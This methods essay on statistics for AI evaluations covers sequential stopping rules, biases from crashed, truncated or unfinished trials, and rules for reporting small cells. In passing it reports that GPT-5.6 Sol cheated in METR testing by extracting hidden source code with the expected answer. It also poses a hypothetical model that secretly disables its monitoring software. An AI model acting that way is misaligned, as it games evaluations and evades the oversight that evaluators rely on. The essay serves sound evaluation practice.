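*CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to reduce the number of answers that need grading. A smaller model first predicts the score for every item in a large pool. The method is then more likely to select items for grading if their predicted scores seem most likely to be wrong. It weights each correction by the inverse of the item's chance of selection, so that the uneven selection doesn't bias the signal used for the interval. Grading stops when the 95% interval is at most 5 points wide.

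The tests covered six pairs of models, one predicting and one evaluated, on three benchmarks. The baseline was an ordinary e-process with randomly chosen items and no predictions.

| Benchmark | Items in pool | Graded by baseline | Graded by CELEUS | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,156 | 54% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 3,242 | 60% |
| AG News (topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 5,840 | 62% |

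These savings are relative to another method that allows stopping at any time. A fixed random sample of about 1,540 items, less than half the number CELEUS graded on MMLU, would give an ordinary 95% interval no wider than 5 points. An evaluator who can choose the sample size in advance and stick to it therefore doesn't need the extra grading. CELEUS also runs the evaluated model on the whole pool before grading begins, so it reduces human labeling but not model calls.

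The method's interval accounts for the pool itself being a sample of all possible items. With the published settings, this alone makes the interval more than 5 points wide for pools of fewer than about 3,500 items. Most agent benchmarks are far smaller, so they could never reach the target.

In simulations, CELEUS's interval missed the true value 2.1% of the time at the stopping point, within the allowed 5%. Cer-Eval, an earlier method, missed it 16.1% of the time. Cer-Eval repeatedly regroups the items based on results so far, then uses the same results to calculate its intervals. CELEUS's guarantee covers only the interval. Its single best estimate is unbiased when the sample size is fixed in advance, but may be biased when the stopping point depends on the results.

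Hsu and Shekhar also tried to choose informative items, using earlier models' records to predict which questions a new model would get right. In their simulations with 500 questions, no selection rule was best in every setting, and random selection was often competitive. A question that is unlikely to be selected gets a large weight when it is chosen. One of their two methods then has to place smaller bets to keep the capital from going negative, so evidence builds up more slowly. The predictions also helped less when the new model was unlike the earlier ones. Their paper is preliminary and uses synthetic data, but random selection is a sensible default for a battery that includes new kinds of models.

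### One sequence for the battery or one per cell

The number of trials needed also depends on whether the evaluator wants to make a claim about the average model or about each model. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares one pooled confidence sequence for an average with separate sequences for each group that are then combined. With J equally important groups and the same total number of trials, the interval for the average is at least √J times wider with separate sequences. Separate sequences also need on the order of J times as many trials to detect a given difference from zero in the average.

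For twenty models, √J is about 4.5. In the running example, a pooled e-process with 1,000 trials estimates the average rate to within about 5 points. Twenty separate sequences with fifty trials each, widened so that they are all valid simultaneously, give an average interval of about ±24 points. The pooled design needs trials that represent the chosen mix of models. One way to get them is to draw the model for each trial at random.

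The comparison somewhat understates how well separate sequences can perform, because Hait combines them by averaging their endpoints, and he notes that sharper ways of combining groups exist. Unlike the pooled sequence, separate sequences also support claims about individual models and let the evaluator change the weights later.

Some claims about several averages need no correction for the number of averages. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that one model beats another under each of five task mixes chosen in advance. Hait points out that each comparison can use the ordinary error level, because the claim requires all five to succeed. If the first model does not truly beat the second under one of the mixes, the evaluator can make the false claim only if the comparison for that mix is wrong.

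### How optstop decides to stop

The UK AI Security Institute's optstop, a free Python package that Pilditch described in August 2026, uses a Bayesian approach to stop testing when an estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. It can stop repeating a single item or stop testing a whole grouping, which is usually one model on one task and so corresponds to a cell.

By default, optstop's main rule stops a grouping when its 97% credible interval is less than 5 points wide. The calculation pools information across items, much as partial pooling does across models. For pass/fail scores, intervals are narrower near 0% and 100%, so a cell whose estimate is extreme by luck will tend to stop a little sooner.

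A fallback rule applies when reaching the target width would take too many trials. It fits a straight line to the most recent widths, 15 by default, and stops the cell when the line is nearly flat and the decline in width isn't speeding up. This can happen while the cell's interval is still wide. In a test with a flatness threshold 100 times looser than the default, the rule saved 75% to 81% of trials whether the target width was 5 points or half a point. Readers therefore need to see the final width as well as the fact that the cell stopped.

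Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare, because a short run may contain none. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target and makes the fallback rule five times stricter. With the default target, the interval must then be less than 1 point wide.

Pilditch tested this caution on simulated data with a success rate of 0.65%. The run stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7% without the caution, but continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8% with it. However, this test applied the caution to estimates below 10%. The default limit is 1%, so a run with default settings would probably also have stopped at 120 trials, when the estimate was 2.7%.

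The caution also applies only when the success rate is near zero, so an evaluator looking for rare harmful responses should count harmful responses as successes. If safe responses count as successes instead, a model that is safe 99.5% of the time gets no extra trials.

### The nine validation settings

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, most with 200 items repeated ten times each, for a total of 2,000 planned trials. Every run went to the end, and the software recorded where it would have stopped the run. Three settings used pass/fail questions, with average scores of about 5%, 50% and 83%. The other six used graded writing tasks, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was limited to 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens per answer and the scores were treated in two ways.

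optstop would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, with an average of 81%. The shortened and full runs differed by 0.006 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.022 at most. Savings were smaller for pass/fail scores, at 59% to 84%, because each trial carries less information than a detailed grade.

This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because the shortened run is part of the full run. The formula for how far estimates move already predicts that the two will be close. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the software would have stopped GPT-4o after 815 trials, when it had answered all 198 questions about four times each. The rest of the run added about six answers to each of the same questions, which can't show whether those questions happened to suit GPT-4o.

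The interval has the same limitation, because optstop estimates the average success rate on the questions already run and leaves out the uncertainty from which questions were chosen. That is how its interval had already reached the 5-point target, when even 815 unrelated trials at a rate near 50% would leave a 97% interval 7.6 points wide. Based on the variance that this stopping point implies, the choice of questions adds a standard error of about 2.7 points. An interval for similar questions in general would be roughly 13 points wide, while the two GPQA scores differed by only 1.1 points.

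This probably also explains why, in Pilditch's simulations with known true rates, intervals meant to have 94% coverage had only about 80%. Pilditch attributes the gap to limited data and to the indirect way the model defines the average. In that simulation, differences between items added as much variance as the randomness left after ten repeats, so an interval that leaves out those differences is too narrow by a factor of √2. It should cover the wider rate about 82% of the time, close to what Pilditch found.

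Pilditch also replayed each run in 15 random orders. For the pass/fail and continuous scores, the interval at the stopping point contained the full run's estimate in all 90 comparisons. This shows that the order of these items mattered little, but the full run is again the standard of comparison. (Random order is a condition of the method, and the Institute's evaluation software doesn't shuffle items by default.)

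optstop is useful for shortening long runs with many repeats. It offers little to a battery with small cells. With fifty single trials at a rate of 30%, a 97% interval for the wider rate is about 28 points wide, so an evaluator who needs 5 points has no trials to spare.

### Does the reason for stopping matter?

Pilditch defends stopping at any time by appealing to the stopping rule principle, which holds that the reason for stopping should not affect what we infer from the data about the true rate. Bayesian inference follows this principle. If a model's true success rate is p, a particular sequence of 6 successes and 4 failures has probability p⁶(1 − p)⁴, whether the evaluator planned ten trials or stopped because of the sixth success. The same prior therefore gives the same posterior in both cases.

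Anscombe (1963) took this side in *Sequential Medical Trials*, a review of a book by Armitage. He argued that error rates over imagined repetitions are the wrong basis for interpreting an experiment, and that the analysis should be based on the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each possible true rate.

Frequentists are concerned with how often a procedure misleads its users. In the James Lind Library's *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting*, a designer of sequential medical trials explains that the usual error formulas apply to a single analysis and fail when researchers keep analysing accumulating data. Stopping plans were meant to control the chance of declaring a difference between equally good treatments.

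Both sides can be right about the cell with 6 successes out of 10. With a uniform prior, its 95% credible interval is 31% to 83%, regardless of how the evaluator decided to stop. The Bayesian calculation is correct for its prior. If true rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, cells with this result would have an average true rate of 58%, and the interval would contain the true rate 95% of the time. But the prior doesn't describe the models in the running example, where every such cell has a true rate of 30% and the interval never contains it.

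A more realistic prior removes much of the conflict. The prior used earlier, worth ten trials at 30%, gives this cell an interval from 24% to 66%, which includes the true rate. An evaluator can use that interval to say where the true rate probably lies, given the prior and the data. But to claim that no more than 5% of equal models will ever be flagged, the evaluator needs a procedure with that error rate, such as a confidence sequence.

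Credible intervals don't generally provide that guarantee. An evaluator with a uniform prior who keeps sampling until the 95% interval excludes 30% will eventually succeed, even if the true rate is exactly 30%. A Bayesian can reply that this may take a very long run, after which the estimate will be very close to 30%. That is reassuring if the size of the difference matters, but less so if a flag triggers action regardless of size.

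A Bayesian who thinks the rate might be exactly 30% can also put that belief in the prior, for example by giving even odds to "exactly 30%" and "some other rate, all equally likely". The posterior odds against 30% then equal the gambler's capital from the e-process above, so 6 successes out of 10 give odds of 2.5 to 1. If the true rate is 30%, the chance that those odds ever reach 20 to 1 is at most 5%, however often the evaluator looks. With this prior, the evaluator can therefore use the odds both as Bayesian evidence and as the basis for a test with a controlled error rate.

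The stopping rule principle also requires that the prior was fixed before the data arrived. For individual items, optstop sets the prior partly from the success rate observed so far, and Pilditch acknowledges that the principle doesn't strictly apply there. He argues this matters little, because the influence of that prior shrinks as trials accumulate and the decision to stop a whole grouping uses fixed priors. The same caution is needed with empirical Bayes estimates for a battery, because their prior comes from the cells the evaluator has been watching.

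## When the finished trials are not a random part of the plan

The formulas for how far an estimate moves assume that the unfinished trials are like the finished ones. In a real battery, a trial may be unfinished because its task is long or the model's program crashed. The interim estimate can then be biased even if nobody selects a result or stops a cell early.

### Short tasks finish first

Suppose a test has 30 short tasks and 20 long ones, and a model succeeds on 60% of the short tasks and 10% of the long ones. If the short tasks finish first, the result at that point is 18 out of 30, or 60%. The long tasks add only two successes, so the final result is 20 out of 50, or 40%.

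The change still equals the share of trials remaining multiplied by the gap between their average and the interim estimate: (20/50) × (10% − 60%) = −20 points. If the finished trials were a random part of the plan, that gap would be zero on average. Here it is −50 points, and rerunning the test in the same order would produce a similar fall.

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty about tasks like those already finished, and their scores cannot show that the remaining tasks are harder. For 18 successes in 30, the Wilson interval runs from 42% to 75%, which excludes the final 40%. With 300 short tasks and 200 long ones, the interval after the short tasks would run from 54% to 65%, so a larger test would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

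Running tasks in the order of a file sorted by difficulty or topic can cause this bias. Starting all fifty tasks at once doesn't prevent it, because the short ones still finish first. The running result then drops from 60% to about 53% after five long tasks finish and 48% after ten, which an observer could mistake for a decline in the model.

Speed can also create false differences between models. If two equally good models work through the same list and one is faster, an interim table might show the faster one at 40% after fifty tasks and the slower one at 60% after thirty.

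### Time limits, crashes and refusals

Some trials never finish, so the bias can remain in the final table. *Setting Limits*, UK AISI's guide to its evaluation software Inspect, recommends limits on time, tokens or cost because an agent can get stuck on a task or run a command that hangs. If all 20 long tasks in the example hit a time limit and count as failures, the result is 18 out of 50, or 36%, which is a fair measure of what the model can do within the limit. If the evaluator drops those tasks, the result is 18 out of 30, or 60%.

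Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Puzzling-Bench*, tested nine models on 255 puzzles and calculated accuracy only on puzzles that didn't end in an error. They warn that the puzzles that timed out were not a random selection, and that leaving them out inflates the accuracy of slow models. Their published counts show how much the treatment of errors could matter for three models with similar scores:

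| Model | Puzzles lost to errors | Accuracy on the rest | Accuracy if errors count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23 | 62.9% | 57.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 26 | 60.7% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol moves from last of the three to first. The right-hand column is an extreme case, since the other two models would probably have solved some of the lost puzzles. The gaps are small enough to be sampling noise, but readers of the published ranking should know that it also depends on the errors.

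Rerunning crashed trials can cause the same bias as dropping them. Suppose an agent succeeds on a task 30% of the time, fails 40% and crashes 30%. If the evaluator reruns every crash until the agent finishes, the success rate becomes 30/(30 + 40), or 43%. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns of this when only some inputs trigger a bug, because the agent gets extra attempts at exactly those inputs. It advises evaluators to check whether retried trials have different results from the rest.

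Crashes do little harm when their cause has nothing to do with the model or the task. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of what influences model behaviour, about 6% of trials failed. The researchers read the error messages and traced more than 95% of the failures to outside infrastructure, such as a failure to fetch an access key. The failures also came in bursts during which every new run failed. The researchers concluded that most of these trials had probably ended before the model wrote anything, so its behaviour couldn't have affected which ones were lost.

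Refusals usually depend on the task. In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) ran a small Claude model on invented office-style episodes. The model refused some steps in 1.1% to 1.6% of the multi-turn episodes. Of the 14 episode templates involved, 13 were set in a laboratory that tracks biological samples. Lencevicius scored refusals as zero. Dropping them would have removed mostly episodes from that setting. Dropping refusals would be even worse in a test of harmful requests, because refusing is the safe behaviour the test is meant to count.

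### Truncated answers

Evaluators often limit answer length, and the software cuts off anything longer. The same limit can cut off some models' answers much more often than others'. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests models for bias in requests that would shift power, set a limit of 5,000 tokens. Two models produced 843 of the 989 truncated answers in Swahili, and *PowerBench* excluded both from its comparison of languages. Excluding them lowered the share of truncated Swahili answers from 5.37% to 0.86%, but the comparison no longer covers those two models.

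Truncation is more dangerous when nobody notices it. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, had one model write tests for a program and then planted small defects in the program to see which ones the tests caught. A second model, the critic, wrote further tests aimed at the defects the first tests missed. Otterson wanted to know whether a critic from another provider would catch more defects than a critic from the same provider. The design crossed five programs with three arrangements, for a total of 15 cells.

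The first analysis found 217 defects that only the other provider's critic caught and none that only the same provider's critic caught (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶). A review after the analysis was finished showed that an output limit had been cutting off long replies from the same-provider model, Claude Sonnet 5. On one program, both of its critic replies had stopped at exactly 16,000 tokens. The software rejected the broken test files with notes that didn't mention truncation, and counted those replies as catching no defects.

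Otterson reclassified four of the counted cells as invalid and reran them with a higher limit where possible. The count fell from 217–0 to 5–0, and the p-value rose to 0.0625, above the registered threshold of 0.05.

The new figures don't show that the critics are equally good. Of the 217 defects, 32 came from a program on which the rerun removed the difference entirely. The other 185 came from a program that is missing from the comparison only because four reruns of its cell ended in a software deadlock. On three of the four remaining programs, both critics caught nearly everything, so the comparison had little chance of finding a difference, as Otterson acknowledges.

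In a second experiment, Sonnet reached the new limit of 32,000 tokens three more times. The software now detected this, and Otterson's registered rules counted those replies as catching nothing. In one run, a formatting error and a truncated reply left the Sonnet critic with no catches, while the other critic caught 39 of the 40 remaining defects. That run accounts for 59% of the other critic's total lead. Leaving it out reduces the average gap in catch rates from 17.8 points to 12.9. The larger figure is the relevant one for somebody choosing a critic for this software, because failed replies would affect that person too. The smaller figure is probably closer to the difference in how well the models write tests.

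### Repairs made midway

Researchers often find faults in a benchmark after they have scored models on it. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, are broken. Some have tests that reject correct solutions, and others have tests that accept incomplete ones, so fixing them could raise or lower a model's score.

Suppose the grader in the running example misses a third of all successes until somebody fixes it after the tenth trial. The first ten trials then average 20% and the next forty average 30%, which gives a final estimate of 28%. If the evaluator kept the model's answers, regrading the first ten corrects this with little work. But regrading only the cells that look too low would create a new bias, because the missed successes in the other cells would stay uncounted.

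A fault in the program that runs the model is more expensive to correct, because it changes the model's answers. Lencevicius had this problem in a study of harnesses, the programs that decide what a model sees at each turn. He tested one model on four games from ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent has to discover the rules as it plays. One harness scored 63 points higher than another, and he measured how much of that gap came from sending the model its own earlier reasoning. His preregistered plan had two runs for each of the 16 combinations of game and harness version. After seeing the results for two of the four versions, he dropped the second runs to save money.

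Partway through the remaining runs, the model's reasoning began to use up the whole token budget for writing summaries, leaving the summaries empty. Lencevicius raised the budget from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens and replaced one of the affected runs, although he had already seen how far it got. The old run had scored 71 and the new one scored 18. Earlier reasoning explains 57% of the gap between harnesses with the new run and 35% with the old one. The study's registered prediction that it would explain at least half therefore holds only with the replacement.

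Lencevicius reports both figures and says the headline depends on that one run. Three of the eight counted runs in the two affected versions also used the old budget, so some comparisons mix the two settings. The missing second runs would have shown how much of this was chance. In another combination that he ran twice, the scores were 58 and 18.

Both of those runs also hit the benchmark's 12-hour limit. The model typically took 51 to 176 seconds per call in the lower-scoring harness and 9 to 32 seconds in the other, so the limit restricted the lower-scoring harness much more. When Lencevicius scored only the first 150 actions of every run, the share explained by earlier reasoning was 71% with the replacement run and 46% with the old one.

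### Runs in which the model cheats

Even when a run finishes normally, it can be unclear how to count it. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

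| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, so it is less neutral than it may seem. The interval under the usual rule ends below the 71 hours that METR got by discarding the attempts, because the interval doesn't account for uncertainty about which rule to use. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

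### Different denominators

When trials are missing for different reasons in different cells, the models' percentages no longer refer to the same tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, evaluators commonly leave out tasks that don't run reliably on their systems. Epoch uses 484 of the 500 tasks, while the published result for GPT-5 used 477 and the one for Claude Sonnet 3.7 used 489. A model that solved 75% of 477 tasks could score from 72% to 76% on all 500. Its score would probably change by less than this range allows, since the excluded tasks had technical faults, but new records on this benchmark in 2025 beat the old ones by a median of only 0.8 points.

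Some measures have denominators that differ between models by design. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) gave eight models the same 500 conversations, in which a seriously ill user plans to treat the illness without a doctor and asks for medication advice three times. Their collapse rate includes only conversations where the model's first reply was safe, and measures the share of these in which a later reply was unsafe. So the denominator ranges from 219 conversations for Llama 4 Maverick to 418 for Grok 4.3.

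| Model | Any unsafe reply (of 500) | Safe first replies | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.6% | 219 | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 86.6% | 371 | 81.9% |

Llama gave unsafe advice in more conversations but has the lower collapse rate. The difference in collapse rates is small enough to be noise. Even a precise collapse rate would be a poor basis for ranking these two models, because it excludes the 55% of conversations in which Llama's first reply was already unsafe. The remaining 219 conversations may be the ones in which staying safe was easiest. Jamil and Schmitt advise reading the collapse rate together with the other measures rather than ranking models by it alone.

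Using only the conversations that both models began safely would make such a comparison fairer. The published counts put the number of such conversations between 90 and 219. But the result would describe only conversations easy enough for both models to start safely, which leaves out many that a safety evaluator would worry about.

Unfinished tasks can cause the same problem. Suppose one model completes all fifty tasks in the earlier example, with 18 successes on the 30 short ones and 8 on the 20 long ones. Another has 20 successes on the short tasks and has not yet run the long ones, where it will have 2 successes. The second model leads by 67% to 60% on the tasks both have completed, but it will lose by 44% to 52% on the full test. The first comparison is fair for short tasks, and the evaluator should label it as a short-task result.

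The set of tasks completed by every model also shrinks quickly as models are added. If each of twenty models independently loses 5% of fifty tasks, only about 18 tasks will have results from all twenty.

Missing trials can also distort cost comparisons. In Otterson's first experiment, the other provider's critic appeared 3.4 times cheaper per defect caught than the Sonnet critic, but its total covered five programs and the Sonnet critic's covered four. On the four programs that both totals covered, it was about 2.5 times cheaper.

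### Random order

The simplest way to protect interim results is to shuffle the tasks before starting, which the stopping rule in optstop also requires. Shuffling alone is not enough when tasks run in parallel, because the short ones in any random batch still finish first. The evaluator should wait to calculate the estimate until every task in a batch has finished or reached its limit. A batch of ten with six short and four long tasks then gives 40% on average, the same as the full test.

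An evaluator who knows which tasks are long can put the right mix in each batch, which also removes some of the noise. Alternating between models guards against other problems, such as a provider outage that affects only one model's runs. But random order doesn't help with trials that never finish.

### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator can always calculate how far the missing trials could move the final estimate. With s successes so far and m of N planned trials missing, the final estimate will be s/N if every missing trial fails and (s + m)/N if every one succeeds. A cell with 20 successes after 40 of its 50 planned trials will therefore end between 40% (20/50) and 60% (30/50).

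These bounds need no assumption about why trials are missing. In the example with short and long tasks, they run from 36% to 76% once the short tasks are done, a range that includes the final result of 40%, which the confidence interval excluded.

The width of these bounds equals the share of trials that are missing, so they are too wide to be informative early on. A cell with 3 successes after ten of fifty trials could finish with a success rate anywhere from 6% to 86%. The bounds are most useful near the end of a battery or when a few trials are permanently lost. Comparisons between models also require a large lead. If two models are each missing ten of fifty trials, the leader needs at least 11 more successes than the other to be certain of finishing ahead.

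The bounds apply to the final estimate and leave out sampling noise. To get a range for the true rate, an evaluator can take the lower end of the Wilson interval for 20 out of 50 and the upper end of the interval for 30 out of 50, which gives 28% to 72%.

Extra information about the missing outcomes can narrow the bounds. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) uses a language model's predictions of those outcomes. In a partly simulated customer-service dataset, the predictions narrowed the bounds by about 89% on average. The method relies on assumptions about how the predictions relate to the outcomes and to the reasons for missing data, so evaluators should also report the bounds computed without the predictions.

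### Rules for failed runs

Evaluators can prevent many disputes by deciding before the first trial which failures count as results and which they will rerun. *Morpheus.AI* (2026), a test of agents that build simulations of living tissue, reran infrastructure failures from scratch with the full four-hour budget but counted time-outs and failed simulations as results. The protocol in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) is stricter. It allows one replacement, and only if the failure happened before the model received the task and was unrelated to the condition being tested. It also keeps both attempts on record.

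*SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark for biological data analysis, counts crashed and missing runs as failures for every model and describes this as conservative. The rule is conservative for a single capability score, but in a comparison it favours the model that crashed less, even if the crashes came from the evaluator's own machines. In an evaluation of harmful behaviour, counting a crash as "no harm" can make the model look safer than it is.

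Some failures don't fit either category. A run may hit its time limit because the model works slowly or because the provider's servers do. Lencevicius allowed a rerun if the model's calls had been more than twice as slow as a set standard. The one run that qualified was just as slow the second time and hit the limit again. His rules also covered the empty summaries. A run that ended in an error got one rerun, and if the rerun ended the same way, it counted as it stood. Under those rules the run that scored 71 would have counted, but Lencevicius amended them after seeing how far it got. An evaluator who changes a rule midway can report the result under both the old and new rules, as he did.

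After a repair, the evaluator should rerun every cell that the fault could have affected, including those with plausible results. This can be expensive. The runs that counted in Otterson's first experiment cost $4.23, out of at least $11.05 spent in total. The original conditions may also be impossible to recreate. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026), a study of how much sixteen models' answers differ, 40 of 450 runs lacked one model's answer after several retries, apparently because of a provider's temporary fault. The researchers left those gaps because rerunning only the failures later would have mixed answers from two periods. Rerunning all the models together would avoid that, but it would also produce new results for cells that had nothing wrong with them.

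## Deciding which cells to report

By the end of a battery, some cells usually have all their planned trials and others have only a few, so evaluators must decide which results to report. They can choose cells by how much data each cell has or by what the data show.

If evaluators report every cell with at least thirty trials, and set the number of trials in each cell without looking at its results, a lucky cell is no more likely to be reported than an unlucky one. The reported estimates are therefore right on average. If evaluators instead report the most striking cells, they tend to pick those that chance has made look extreme, so the reported estimates are too extreme on average.

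### Five rules applied to six cells

Suppose six models take a test with fifty planned trials each, and models usually succeed about 30% of the time. The table shows which results an evaluator would report under five rules, using 95% Wilson intervals.

| Model | Result | Interval | All planned trials done | At least 30 trials | Interval no wider than 25 points | Significantly different from 30% | Highest or lowest rate |
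|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% | no | no | no | no | no |
| B | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| C | 20 of 40 | 35% to 65% | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| D | 1 of 50 | 0.4% to 10% | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| E | 15 of 50 | 19% to 44% | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| F | 25 of 50 | 37% to 63% | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

Requiring all planned trials is the strictest rule about the amount of data. A minimum of thirty trials also includes model C, which is reasonable if its last ten trials are missing because the provider withdrew the model, but a mistake if they are missing because those tasks were the longest.

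Neither rule helps if the results influenced the number of trials. In the earlier example, the developer extended only the cells with four or more harmful responses. Only those cells would meet a minimum of thirty trials, and their harmful response rate averages 33%, although the true rate is 30%.

An interval's width depends on the result as well as the amount of data, so a limit on width selects cells partly by their results. Models E and F both have fifty trials, but only E qualifies, because intervals are narrower for rates near 0% or 100%. In the running example at fifty trials, a cell meets the 25-point limit if it has at most 15 successes or at least 35. About 57% of the cells would qualify, with an average success rate of 25%, compared with 36% for the rest. If successes are harmful responses, a table of only the qualifying cells would make the models look safer than they are.

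Evaluators can avoid this by turning the width limit into a number of trials. The Wilson interval is widest when the estimate is 50%, and for a limit w it stays within the limit for every possible result once

n ≥ 1.96² × (1/w² − 1)

A limit of 25 points therefore requires 58 trials, and a limit of 30 points requires 39. Every cell with at least that many trials qualifies, whatever its result.

Reporting only significant cells distorts the results much more. In the running example at fifty trials, about 4% of cells differ significantly from 30%. The significant cells above 30% average 46%, and those below it average 15%. Reporting the cells that look most interesting has a similar effect, since the highest of the twenty cells averages 42%.

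### The US standard for health statistics

The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) has a published rule for the same problem. It produces official figures from health surveys and from birth and death records, often broken down into small groups. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, set out these steps:

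1. Suppress the percentage if it rests on fewer than 30 people or events, or if the effective sample size is below 30. (The effective sample size is the equivalent number of unrelated observations.)
2. Otherwise, calculate a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, or a version of it adapted to complex surveys. Suppress the percentage if the interval is 30 points wide or more, and print it if the interval is at most 5 points wide.
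3. For widths in between, divide the width by the percentage itself. Suppress the percentage if this relative width is more than 130%.

An official reviews percentages of exactly 0% or 100% that pass the other checks, and also survey estimates whose precision is itself poorly measured.

A cell with 3 successes in 10 trials fails at the first step. It would fail the others too, because its interval is 59 points wide and its relative width is 195%. These are the outcomes for several possible cells with independent trials:

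| Result | Interval width | Relative width | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 59 points | 195% | Suppress: too few trials |
| 20 of 40 | 32 points | 65% | Suppress: interval too wide |
| 1 of 50 | 11 points | 530% | Suppress: relative width too large |
| 8 of 50 | 22 points | 137% | Suppress: relative width too large |
| 9 of 50 | 23 points | 127% | Print |
| 15 of 50 | 27 points | 89% | Print |
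| 49 of 50 | 11 points | 11% | Print, with a footnote |

Low rates are more likely to fail the limit on relative width. With fifty trials, NCHS would suppress any cell with one to eight successes. Whether a cell passes also depends on which behaviour the evaluator counts. If a model gives one harmful response in fifty, its harmful rate of 2% fails but its safe rate of 98% passes. Parker and colleagues give a similar example from a survey of children's blood pressure. NCHS would suppress an estimate that 2.0% of one group had elevated pressure but print that 98.0% did not, with a footnote that the complement may be unreliable. Readers could still calculate the suppressed figure by subtraction.

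A battery with related questions would be less likely to pass the first step. The fifty trials on ten reading passages in the earlier example gave only about as much information as 17 unrelated trials, so even 15 successes in 50 would fail that step.

Before 2017, NCHS often judged survey percentages by the standard error divided by the percentage, with 30% as a common limit. Parker (2022), in *NCHS Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts*, told the agency's advisers that the new standard generally led it to print more estimates. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts* (2023) added separate rules for rates and counts. The thresholds for proportions are less rigid outside the agency's own publications. CDC's *Reliability of Estimates*, a guide for analysts of a national health survey, presents them as one option to consider.

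### Suppressing a cell or printing a warning

NCHS needs an automatic rule partly because many of its reports have no room for standard errors or intervals. A reader of those reports would see only "2%" and could not tell how much data it was based on. Evaluators who publish online can print the counts and interval for every cell, so they have less reason to suppress cells.

The best argument for suppressing small cells is that people quote the percentage and drop the interval. If a table shows 60% for model B, someone will report that it beat model F's 50%, despite any footnote. A report can make this less likely without hiding data by printing "6 of 10" instead of "60%", listing models alphabetically and leaving small cells out of any ranking.

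Suppression does the most harm when a behaviour is rare and serious. Suppose that in one of ten trials, a model secretly disables the software that monitors it. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the rate runs from 0.3% to 45%, which is too wide to be useful for comparing models, and a report that followed the NCHS thresholds would omit the result. But if a person reads the transcript and confirms what happened, one case is enough to show that the model can do this.

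The rule can also hide a model that really stands out. Suppose twenty models each run fifty trials, and about 5% of all trials produce harmful responses. If one model has 8 harmful responses, the NCHS rule would suppress its 16% rate. But if all twenty models had a true rate of 5%, only about 6% of such evaluations would include any model with 8 or more harmful responses, so a developer or regulator would want to know about that cell.

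Pooling recovers some of this information. If those twenty models have 50 harmful responses in 1,000 trials, the overall rate is 5%, with an interval from 3.7% to 6.5%. That easily meets the standard, although nearly every individual cell fails it. Parker and colleagues recommend combining groups when the separate figures are too uncertain. The combined figure doesn't show which models produced the harmful responses, so the evaluator still needs to print each model's counts.

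In shorter reports, NCHS also lets analysts print an estimate that fails the standard if it is important and readers can interpret it properly, but they have to justify this and mark the estimate as unreliable. For most batteries, I would instead print every cell's counts, flag the small cells, and require a reason for withholding anything.

### Limiting claims to totals

Some researchers use small cells on purpose and draw conclusions only from their totals. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, studied routers, which are programs that choose a model for each question. Fourteen models answered 294 questions across seven kinds of task and three languages, so each model had only 14 questions for each combination of task and language. Lee states that no claim rests on a single cell, but notes that the paper makes some exceptions.

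Lee ran everything twice with the same settings and counted an answer as correct only if it was correct both times. Perfect routing would have answered 29 more questions correctly than the best single model. Assigning one fixed model to each kind of task achieved 21 of those 29 gains, so Lee concludes that a router would mostly need to recognise the kind of task.

Totals are more precise than single cells, but adding up cells doesn't remove selection bias. Lee chose the best model for each group of questions and then scored it on the same questions. In an extreme case where fourteen models all have a true rate of 80% and independent results, the best score in a 14-question cell would average 96%, and a total over many such cells would be just as inflated. The effect is smaller in Lee's data because the models answered the same questions and often failed together. Scoring the chosen models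 on new questions would show how much of the gain is real, but Lee acknowledges that the study didn't include any.

Lee based the threshold for comparing models on the repeated run, in which 5.37% of individual scores changed. Lee calls a gap in accuracy "unresolved" if it is no larger than that figure, or than a similar figure of 3.06% from an earlier check. At the 5.37% threshold, nine of the fourteen models are tied with the leader or too close to separate from it. Lee still reports the size and direction of unresolved gaps so that readers can apply their own threshold.

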